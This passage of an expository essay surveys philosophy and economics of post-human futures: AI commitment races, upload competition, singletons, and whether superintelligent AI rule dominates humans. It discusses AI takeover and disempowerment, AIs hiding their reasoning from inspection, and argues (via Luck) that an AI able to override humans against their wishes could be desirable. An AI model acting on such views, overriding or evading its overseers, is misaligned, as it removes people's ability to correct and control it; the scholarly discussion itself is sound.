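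Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage if resources produce suffering more efficiently than they produce happiness. If a unit of resources can create a hundred times as much bad as good, a civilisation that spends 1 per cent of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good lives does slightly more harm than good. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that unless someone prevents threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing". People with scruples may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people without scruples. A law against extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to one that worked.

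One proposed defence is a "surrogate goal". Bob alters himself so that he also dreads something harmless, such as somebody painting a certain rock green, and hopes Alice will threaten to do that instead. If she carries out that threat, no animal suffers. DiGiovanni includes surrogate goals among the commitments AI systems might learn to make.

Minds that can bind themselves may also have reason to commit too soon. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out his steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before either notices, they crash. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen to any agents that decide entirely by expected consequences, because they give in to threats they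 believe and make threats they expect to work.

AI systems that want to be fair might still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two that each resolve to punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they must divide 100 units of computing time, and the second can use at most 50. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first system gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If the first system has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second to the Nash rule, their demands add up to about 117 units, so each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

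Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent minds might not see this coming, because the pressure is to commit before the other side does, and therefore before thinking it through. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by saying that humans can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might do so by editing its code. He describes his claims as weakly held, though, and doesn't say that disaster is likely.

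Conditional commitments might make these races less dangerous. DiGiovanni's model allows an AI to bind itself in stages, or to adopt a policy that depends on what the other side's program would do. Two systems could agree to reconsider incompatible demands. But the model doesn't guarantee that they will, and each side can refuse to look at the other's commitments to avoid being influenced by them. In April 2025 a writer posted a solution under the title *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), then announced within days that it might have a fatal flaw. The writer still thought the idea could stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster. Such races should be less dangerous for minds that have long lived under common institutions than for strangers who bind themselves before they meet.

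### Who can read whom?

Tennenholtz's players trust the computer that compares and runs their programs, but in politics somebody owns the computer. A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one, or keep a second army of copies on machines that B doesn't know about. B would have to keep inspecting A's hardware as well as its code for as long as the agreement lasted.

Even if one side honestly shows its code, the other side may not learn much from it. Current AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand, and nobody can reliably predict from them how a system will behave in a new situation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities, in part because such systems are hard to interpret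 and their capabilities are hard to measure. Better inspection methods might change this, but a mind that could redesign itself might also learn to hide things from them.

Transparency could also run in only one direction, because an AI that let humans inspect its mind would not be able to inspect theirs. *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses offers to AI systems with bad goals, notes that the AI can't be sure humans will keep their side of a deal, so humans must offer more. If an AI would cooperate for a guaranteed reward of 10 but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that humans will deliver, they must promise 20.

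The reverse case, in which post-humans could predict a human negotiator's every concession but remain unreadable themselves, is more worrying for humans. In the earlier example, a post-human A that knew exactly how much war would harm B could demand just under 0.7 and be sure of getting it. The two sides would avoid war, but A would take almost everything they saved by doing so.

### What the weak can expect

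When parties bargain to avoid a fight, a party too weak to fight has little to bargain with. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A has a 0.95 chance of winning a war, and war would do 0.1 of damage to B. Fighting is then worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to B, so B will accept a deal that gives it nothing. Humans living among much stronger beings would face this danger under what Barry calls justice as mutual advantage, and an agreement that A can't break doesn't protect B if it gives B nothing.

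Tennenholtz's method can also support very unequal deals. He proves that programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its score. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate while Ben's defects with probability 0.6. Ben then averages 4.2 points and Ann 1.2. If Ann switches to a different program, Ben's always defects and she gets at most one point, so she does better by accepting the deal.

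The strong can also keep peace among themselves by taking from the weak. Fearon describes how, in classical European diplomacy, a power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take some too, so that they would not be tempted to attack. Russia, Prussia and Austria settled a dangerous rivalry this way in 1772, when each took a piece of Poland. Post-humans might divide up human property in the same way. Weak peoples have sometimes survived because their conquerors quarrelled, and conquerors who could bind themselves to agreements would quarrel less often. A ruling group might also use the tools that make agreements binding to hold power indefinitely.

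### Could humans borrow the same tools?

Humans already make some promises easier to check. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases. People who don't trust each other can also leave money with a third party who pays it out when both have done their part.

AI could extend these methods without putting a post-human in charge. Suppose the prize in the ten-period example is a mine, and both countries give control of it to a machine whose design each has inspected. The machine gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 in every period. Once A is strong, it could seize the mine, so the machine must also be able to wreck the mine if anyone tries. A then does better by keeping the agreement, even if nobody can read its leaders' brains. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly suggests that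 treaties between major powers on sharing resources would probably rely on AI for monitoring and enforcement.

Some of these agreements would have to be made early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that certain bargains benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two countries that don't know which of them will gain more from AI could agree now to share the gains, but the winner would have no reason to sign later. However, people might commit to terms with enormous consequences before they understand them. The proposed safeguards include a test of whether the parties understand the deal and a cap on the share of future resources they can stake.

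Redesigned minds would still have one advantage over humans with such tools, because they could verifiably lose the desire to break an agreement. A machine can penalize a human ruler for breaking a promise, but it can't show that he no longer wants to, so he and his successors may keep looking for a way around the penalty. This advantage matters most when no machine can hold what is in dispute, for example when one side fears a secret weapon that the other might build in ten years. In disputes over territory, money or computing power, humans with good tools could probably get much of the same benefit. Neither humans nor post-humans would get it against a rival that wants no agreement at all.

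The tools may also arrive too late for the dispute in which people most need them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligence. The state that succeeds might almost immediately become far stronger than its rivals, who can foresee this, as B can in the ten-period example. The post argues that this creates a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. Humans would be making the promises at that stage, and they would have to check them with whatever means they had by then.

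## Would competition among post-humans undermine good government?

Even if post-humans were kind and kept their agreements, they might be badly governed, because competition could determine which groups survive. Groups that work without rest, or strip a region bare and move on, might grow faster than groups that look after their members. If nobody restrained these faster-growing groups, they would eventually hold most of the world's resources, even if most post-humans disliked how they lived.

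### Minds that only work

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will keep leading in good directions because it has done so up to now. He says past progress may have been luck, since every observer would look back on a long record of success even if life had died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before observers evolved there. He adds that even if the progress was not luck, it might stop.

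In "The Future of Human Evolution", Nick Bostrom describes two ways competition could go wrong. In the first, "uploads", human minds copied from brains into computers, stop doing arithmetic because they can rent a specialist program that does it better. Later they rent programs to handle language, and finally to manage their own lives. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy might end up as a network of highly capable modules, none of them conscious. In the second scenario, workers stay conscious but lose the time they had for friendship, jokes and music, because it is time away from work. The fittest life might be endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

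An economy with no conscious members would be worthless, but like the universe of paperclips, it couldn't be badly governed because it would have nobody to govern. The drudges are a political problem because they are conscious and live under a government. If that government can't let them rest without falling behind its rivals, it will fail them however good its constitution is.

Play and art might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail impresses peahens because only a healthy bird can grow one, and wit or dancing may impress people for a similar reason. Bostrom doubts that this would protect play and art, because uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive watches. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid either scenario,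 and doesn't predict that either will happen.

### Wages when workers can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explains why such minds might be poor. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She can borrow the price of a new computer, copy herself onto it, and leave the copy to repay the loan from its wages. If she does this whenever the copy's life would be worth living, she will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest she would accept.

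Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that running a copy of an uploaded lawyer costs $5,000, and that she thinks life is worth living on $6,000. Her copies alone will push the whole profession's wage down towards $6,000, and lawyers who want more will lose their jobs. In a later passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Hanson expects the wages of uploads in general to fall to near the cost of the hardware they run on.

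A welfare state could not easily prevent this. Bostrom points out that a population of uploads might double in days. If it doubled every week, one upload would become more than a billion in 30 weeks. A government that guaranteed everyone a minimum income and let everyone copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. To keep the guarantee, it would have to control reproduction, which liberal states mostly leave to their citizens.

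Hanson does not regard this future as a disaster. He expects total wealth to rise and values to evolve so that most uploads value life even when it is hard or short. He therefore thinks everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them. In a remark quoted by Econlib, he said the few remaining biological humans might even stay rich while most of their descendants live near subsistence.

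The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that Hanson predicts how uploads would behave from how ordinary humans behave, although only a tiny, hand-picked group would be copied. Caplan suggests that these would be the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If he is right, the labour market would also produce ideal subjects for a bad ruler. They might sincerely endorse their government, but only because employers had stopped copying anyone inclined to object. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that they were treated well, just as it would be if a ruler had designed their minds to be satisfied.

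### A race between the stars

The same reasoning applies to groups that settle new territory. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to stars or other oases, build up resources there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. After many generations, the colonists at the front all use close to the fastest possible strategy, because slower ones have fallen behind. On average, only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

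Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects life on the colonization frontier to have few luxuries and to be about as tough as it has been for wild animals and most humans in history. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. But he writes that these colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". Human history gives him some support. The villagers of Törbel were not rich, yet they managed their common pasture well for centuries.

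Competition between groups can also improve order within them. Hanson suggests that a very intense race might select for extreme cooperation among neighbouring colonists and their descendants. A colony whose members cheated and robbed one another would probably be slow to launch its seeds, so a fast-growing group has a reason to treat its useful members fairly, though not to look after those it can do without.

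How much selection there is depends on how many generations settlement takes. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes fairly short journeys and therefore many generations, each of which gives faster strategies another chance to spread further than slower ones. *Space races* points out that long-range settlement would involve few generations and might lead to different strategies. If one civilisation could send ships directly to most of the galaxies it will ever reach, its founders' intentions would matter much more.

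Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued in 1983 that selection would favour peaceful civilisations, because violent ones destroy themselves soon after they get apocalyptic weapons. The survivors would be used to living with other groups in mutual respect. This argument is reasonable while a civilisation lives on one planet, where a single war could kill everyone, but it is weaker once colonies are light-years apart. Selection for peace also wouldn't favour democracy over tyranny, since a tyranny that avoided war would survive as easily.

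### Can a good society copy its rivals?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the general problem in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He begins by separating labour from the values that direct it. He thinks that once AI is advanced enough, biological humans will be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but that human values could still compete through AI systems that work for people. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need to be good at guarding, because the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Similarly, AI systems might earn money and fight wars for people, who would then use the gains for whatever they care about.

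Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers can make AI systems pursue human values without making them less efficient, and asks what problems would remain. One is a race that leaves every participant worse off. Two states might each build a huge arsenal because the other is building one, or two civilisations might waste a galaxy's resources on speed when both would rather go slower. All of them would gain by stopping together, so an agreement they could trust would solve the problem. Redesigned minds might be better than humans at making such agreements.

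A harder problem arises when one side has an advantage because of what it values. Here Carlsmith uses Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that good values bring no inherent disadvantage because their holders can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, a group that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and a group that wants to fill it with paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and they need to differ only in how they finally use them.

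Carlsmith doubts that treaties always work. His main example is a "locust", an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maker would gladly sign a treaty against this because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, but no treaty could satisfy a locust, since it wants to burn the galaxy.

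Even in a race against locusts, a patient society might lose fairly little. It could expand as fast as they do and wait to build good lives in each region until the race had moved on. The race has to end, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach. If carrying a record of its real purpose slowed the society's ships by one part in a million, they would be 5,000 light-years behind after a journey of five billion light-years, a gap much smaller than the width of the Milky Way. But the society would have to remember its purpose for all that time, and it would have used up many of the resources along the way.

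Patience doesn't help a society that values a way of acting rather than an outcome. Carlsmith notes that some groups won't lie or steal, and that the most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny. A free society can't copy a rival's forced labour and stay free. An instrumentalist might accept a thousand years of harsh government to get a much longer period of good government afterwards. For a proceduralist, a thousand years without elections would wrong everyone who lived during that time, and later elections couldn't repair that. Free societies can therefore copy fewer strategies than societies that care only about their final goal.

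Carlsmith admits that the locust is a slightly unfair opponent, since he can pick the most troublesome of all possible values and competition may never produce them. But he thinks there is a general pressure toward such values, because an agent that starts to enjoy power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants power only as a means to something else.

A common reply is that freedom is a competitive advantage, because liberal democracies have done better than dictatorships. Carlsmith warns that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political systems. It also comes from economies that depended on human workers. Free countries prospered partly because educated people work and invent more when they can speak, move and keep what they earn, and a ruler with an obedient AI workforce could do without those people. Other advantages of freedom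 might last longer. For example, a ruler who punishes bad news will get worse information, whether it comes from human officials or machines.

The experiments with AI agents also suggest that the political effects of competition depend on the rules. When agents imitated successful ones, selfishness spread under some rules and cooperation under others.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

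Suppose a well-governed group holds 99 per cent of all resources and grows at 9 per cent a year, because it spends something on leisure, courts and people who can't work. A ruthless group starts with the other 1 per cent and grows at 10 per cent. The two are equal after *t* years, when

0.01 × 1.10^*t* = 0.99 × 1.09^*t*

so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503 years.

| Year | Ruthless group's share |
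|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 9% |
| 503 | 50% |
| 750 | 90% |
| 1,006 | 99% |

The result depends on the growth continuing, which it probably couldn't. By year 503 each group would have more than six quintillion times what the whole world had at the start. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times as much. If we measure resources as energy, the two groups would be using all of the Sun's output after about 352 years, when the ruthless group would have only a fifth. If growth stopped there and nobody stole anything, the well-governed group would keep the other four fifths.

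Post-human groups might expand to other stars, but the speed of light would prevent their growth from remaining exponential. The space a group can reach increases with the cube of its speed, so a group that spreads 1 per cent faster reaches about 3 per cent more. Hanson notes that a wave of settlement moving at 79 per cent of another's speed covers about half as much space. Being slightly faster would still matter a great deal where two groups wanted the same stars, since the first to arrive would take them.

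The table also doesn't show whether the well-governed group can keep what it has. Bostrom distinguishes losing one's resources to a rival from keeping them while one's share of the total shrinks. In the second case, the well-governed group could be far richer in year 1,006 than at the start, even with 1 per cent of everything. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the ruthless group would have used up resources that could have supported good lives. A small, free society could survive indefinitely while nearly everyone else lived under the ruthless group, so any judgement about the quality of government depends on whether we ask if good government survives anywhere or how most people are ruled.

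The survival of a slower, well-governed group depends on defence being easier than attack. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis needs few resources to defend itself against invaders, though perhaps not against long-distance weapons. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, but this is a guess about technology that nobody has built. If attack is easier, the slower group might have to match its rival's spending on weapons and give up what made it well governed.

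Common rules would change the result more reliably. An annual tax of about 0.91 per cent on the ruthless group's holdings would cut its growth to 9 per cent and keep each group's share constant. The other group could easily enforce the tax in year 100, but by year 750 the ruthless group would have to agree to it.

### Is a world authority the cure?

Bostrom considers whether a society could prevent ruthless minds from appearing. Digital minds could check their copies so carefully that random mutation almost never happened. But minds also change as they learn, and preventing every dangerous change might require a "fossilized" society in which nobody could experiment. Also, some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He therefore prefers to change which kinds of minds succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising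 minds that keep a full human range of interests.

He argues that only a singleton could do this in the long run. A country that taxed its most productive minds would grow more slowly than countries that didn't, so competition would reappear between countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop their protections before losing anything. Hanson (2003) accepted a similar premise, writing that nobody could take over evolution over long timescales "short of a unified control over the universe".

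The claim that any protection is eventually fatal may be too strong. Britain limited children's working hours in its textile mills in 1833 and remained the leading industrial power for decades. Some protections recover their costs, and a country with other advantages can keep some that don't. But Carlsmith's warning about short records applies here too, since a disadvantage too small to matter over fifty years might matter over five thousand.

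If a singleton is necessary, there may be a deadline for creating it. Hanson argues that a central power could restrain early colonists because later, more advanced ships could overtake them. Once technology stops improving and enough different groups are moving away quickly, threats and rewards from the centre can no longer reach the colonists at the front.

Bostrom (2006) notes in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. In the 2004 paper, he says that it might interfere very little in people's lives. It would still need enormous powers. To prevent ruthless minds from taking over, it would have to know what people were creating on their private computers, stop ships from leaving, and defeat any member that refused to obey. It could use the same powers against peaceful critics, who would have no other country to flee to. Ambitious people would compete to control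 it, and that competition might still select ruthless rulers, now within one organisation. Bostrom acknowledges the risk that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

Carlsmith is more openly torn. His possible remedies include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He compares these restrictions to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. An authority enforcing them would need great foresight, and like a guild or monopoly it might keep out newcomers who would have done better. He also thinks unrestrained competition may be less bleak than the word "locust" suggests, because beings that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and they may well be conscious and as varied as an ecosystem. Even so, he concludes that the best futures would require restraining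 competition a good deal, at least from agents with locust-like values.

How much central power is justified depends on which problem is real. An arms race that both sides dislike needs a treaty and inspectors, and a modest difference in growth needs a tax that a large coalition can enforce. Only something like a locust seems to require control over what kinds of mind anyone may create. Nobody knows whether competition would produce locusts, so the case for such a powerful authority is currently weak. But if Hanson is right about the deadline, the evidence could arrive after it is too late to create one.

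### Do human-led futures escape the pressure?

Keeping humans in charge would not end the competition. An army that lets AI systems choose its targets may defeat one that waits for a general's approval, and a company run by AI may undercut one with a human board. Human rulers could therefore delegate more and more decisions to keep up, and gradually lose control without anyone seizing it. Citizens would be in a position similar to that of Hanson's contract lawyers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI able to do every job might push human wages below what a person needs to live. People who owned shares or land could still live well, but the rest would depend on their government or on charity.

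Biological humans have the advantage of reproducing slowly. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study. If 10,000 people kept up that rate, and every child survived and stayed in the community, they would number about 7.6 billion after nine generations, or more than two centuries. Uploads that doubled every week would grow by the same factor in about 20 weeks. A legislature has time to notice and respond to growth that takes two centuries, but perhaps not to growth that takes 20 weeks.

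Post-humans might have the advantage of being able to copy their values accurately. Human children never share all their parents' values, so every human society changes over the generations, whether or not its members want it to. Digital minds could preserve a commitment to fair government much more faithfully, which would leave less variation for competition to act on, but they could also preserve mistakes just as faithfully.

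A human-led future might also need more restraint on competition than a post-human one. As Carlsmith points out, people who want human labour to remain important in the long run would have to accept massive constraints on competition. Keeping humans in power would require the same if post-humans would be better at running armies and economies. Any country that let post-humans take over could gain an advantage, so the others would have to stop it or follow it. A permanent human government might therefore need many of the powers that make a singleton dangerous in order to police the creation of new minds everywhere.

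## Can people be free under rulers far superior to them?

Suppose humans lose the competition but come to no harm. AI systems make all the final decisions and make them well, so nobody goes hungry, the courts are fair, and people live more or less as they please. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck recounts two reactions to this prospect. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that we would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time.

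Rulers far superior to their subjects would get very good results. Their subjects might still complain that they weren't free, or that the rulers had no right to rule.

### What makes a person unfree

On one common view of liberty, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants, so contented pets would be almost entirely free. Philip Pettit defends an older "republican" view, on which freedom is the absence of domination. In his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

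- it has the capacity to interfere, whether or not it ever does;
- it can interfere arbitrarily, meaning that the other has no control over the interference;
- the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference can be arbitrary without being random or cruel. A tax inspector who applies a law that voters can repeal does not dominate taxpayers, but a landlord who can evict a tenant whenever he likes dominates her even if he is fond of her. Pettit compares people in her position to a horse that is still bridled while its rider lets it wander where it pleases. Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), recalls Pettit's example of a slave whose master is powerful but kind and never gives him an order, and most of us feel that this slave is not free.

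Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough way to detect domination. People who don't dominate one another can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. A tenant fails the test if she laughs at her landlord's jokes because she needs her lease renewed.

### The argument about pets

In 2023 Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI. As Luck reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly like this:

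1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

The first three steps come from Pettit, so the dispute is mainly about the fourth. One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow answers that it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. A more promising objection is that the AI could ask people what they want and then do it, much as a civil service carries out the wishes of a parliament. Sparrow replies that citizens must also be able to stop a government when its reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and he doubts that humans could overthrow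 a superintelligence. They could not meet it as equals either, so they would fail the eyeball test.

Luck uses air travel to explain why this matters. Most people board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. If Sparrow is right, creating a superintelligence is like boarding the second plane, because even the best possible outcome is bad.

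The fourth step depends on how much power the AI has. A superintelligent adviser that had no weapons, money or followers, and that humans could switch off, would not dominate anyone. Sparrow's argument therefore applies only if people can't keep the AI in that position.

### Would God dominate us too?

Luck replies by putting God in place of the AI. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a God is also perfectly good, because he knows which action is best and has no irrational impulses to distract him from it. Luck's argument requires only that this God be able to intervene in the world, even if he never has.

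Each of Sparrow's points then applies to God. If a dictator's benevolence doesn't prevent domination, God's goodness doesn't either. God might consult everyone before flooding the world, but nobody could stop the flood, remove God from power or face God as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who hope that God exists, whether or not they believe so, must reject at least one of the argument's premises.

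Luck rejects the first premise, using two imagined futures. In both, humans use a friendly AI to transform themselves, become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humans in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have alongside a being that would override us only when that was right. He compares this to the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would sacrifice the care and intimacy that children need.

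Some philosophers would accept the conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. A bigger difficulty for Luck is that Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and might do so only when they could no longer respond. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

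One can also respond to his two futures without valuing freedom less. The aliens have freedom too, so a republican could approve of stopping the attack because it prevents far more domination than it causes. But if only an uncontrollable AI could have saved the aliens, the republican has to accept that some domination is worth having.

### An AI that could not want to harm us

Engineers might try to build an AI that cannot want to harm us. Sparrow thinks human freedom would require an AI that could not act against our interests, but he wonders whether a mind with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck answers that ordinary people have limits of this kind and are still agents. Most of us, for example, could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun.

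Whether this AI would dominate us depends on what we mean by saying it "could" crush us. It would succeed if it tried, but there is no chance that it will try. A dam could flood the valley below it, but it doesn't dominate the villagers, because it has no will. If an AI's harmlessness were as reliable as the laws of physics, people might be about as free as villagers below a well-built dam.

However, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Suppose the AI wants only our good and concludes that mountaineering is bad for us because it kills people every year. It closes the mountains, and the climbers cannot overrule it. Pettit regards this sort of paternalism as a clear example of domination, because the AI imposes its view of the climbers' interests over their own.

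An AI of this kind would leave us free only if we had the final say over what harms us. That might be possible if the AI could alter itself and let others check the alteration. If it had provably bound itself to obey a human veto, humans would control it even though they would lose any fight with it. Sparrow's demand that people be able to overthrow their rulers then looks too strict. But humans would have to be sure that the alteration was real.

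Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of AI systems could also develop institutions that limit each member's power over humans. These institutions would protect people from a rogue member but would not give them any control over the group.

### Does the objection condemn ordinary governments?

No single citizen can defeat the police, and few populations could defeat a modern army. If domination just meant living under a power one couldn't beat, almost everyone would already be dominated. On Pettit's account, citizens can avoid domination by controlling their government together, through elections, courts and public protest. Human rulers also need other humans to carry out their orders, while a ruler with machines for soldiers would not. When the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991, their commandos refused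 to attack.

Democracies do let majorities overrule minorities. Estlund, quoted in Landa and Pevnick (2019), argues that a losing voter is subject to the majority only in that one case, whereas giving power to the wise would formally and permanently subject some people to certain others. Landa and Pevnick warn that this argument may not apply to representative democracy, even if it is a good defence of direct democracy.

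Some minorities also lose every election. Catholics in Northern Ireland lived under unionist governments from 1921 to 1972, with no realistic prospect of voting them out. Pettit's theory condemns that kind of democracy, but less than rule by a superintelligence, because Catholics could still march, publish, go to court and appeal to London. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so he can say that a government dominates its people somewhat without putting them in the position of pets.

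Employers, violent husbands and corrupt officials dominate many people whom present states fail to protect. If domination comes in degrees, a superintelligent ruler might reduce some forms of it by ending nearly all domination of humans by other humans, even while holding complete power over everyone. Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. But his republic has to guard against the arbitrary power of the state as well as that of private people, so its citizens would still need some control over the creatures who ran it.

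### Is knowing better enough to give a right to rule?

A government can restrict people's freedom and still have a right to do so, so legitimacy is a separate question from freedom. Joseph Raz's service conception is the theory most favourable to a superior ruler, since its main test is whether obeying helps people act better on their own reasons. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions. Acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself, and the ruler must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons.

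On Raz's view, a legitimate command replaces a person's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. To see why, suppose Maria faces 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 70 right by herself, while an AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree on 34 decisions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If Maria follows the AI except when she disagrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and gets 70 right. To get 90 right, she has to let the AI's answer replace her own. She could do better than that only if she could pick out some of the seven disagreements in which she was right.

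Even a perfect ruler should leave some choices to people, because it matters that they decide for themselves. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they choose. An AI might pick a better husband for Maria than she could, but her marriage is valuable partly because she chose it. Rules about epidemics or polluted rivers are different, because most people care more about whether these rules work than about having written them. A proceduralist would reply that people also have an interest in making their own laws together.

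Raz added in 2006 that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. This might disqualify a ruler whose reasoning no human could follow. People could compare its forecasts of floods or inflation with what happened, but they might have no way to check a moral judgement, or a policy meant to bring benefits in three hundred years. Kirby argues that Raz needs this requirement to make obeying an authority compatible with relying on one's own judgement, but has to drop it to keep his view that governments may promote the good life. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the requirement itself. Without it, a wise ruler could have authority over people who had no way to tell that it was wise.

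Others object that Raz's test justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz's complaint that the test allows rational, expert dictators to be legitimate. An instrumentalist might reply that we hate dictators because they are usually neither rational nor expert. But if the right to rule depended only on good decisions, it would be hard to explain why it is wrong for a competent general to seize power from a mediocre elected government.

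### Estlund and the expert who wants to be boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

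Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so Nazis can't veto a justification, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope communicates directly with God, this would not justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that he does.

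Bryan Caplan was unconvinced, writing in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seemed a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". But Estlund does not defend democracy by numbers or fairness alone. He points out that if fairness were enough, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which are cheaper and also give everyone the same chance of affecting the result, which is zero.

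He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner after a proper trial, even if the jury got it wrong, because trials have some tendency to find the truth. He thinks democratic laws can likewise bind people even when they are unjust, within limits, as long as no more accurate procedure is acceptable to every qualified point of view.

This defence might fail against an AI with a long enough record. Suppose an AI had correctly predicted the effects of every tax law for eighty years. No reasonable person would doubt that it understood taxes better than the voters. If every qualified view came to accept its decisions as well as its forecasts, Estlund's standard would favour the AI over democracy. Disagreement about values would probably prevent such agreement. A perfect forecast of how many jobs a law will eliminate and how many species it will save doesn't settle how many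 jobs a species is worth. People could reasonably trust the AI's forecasts without trusting its judgment about that trade-off.

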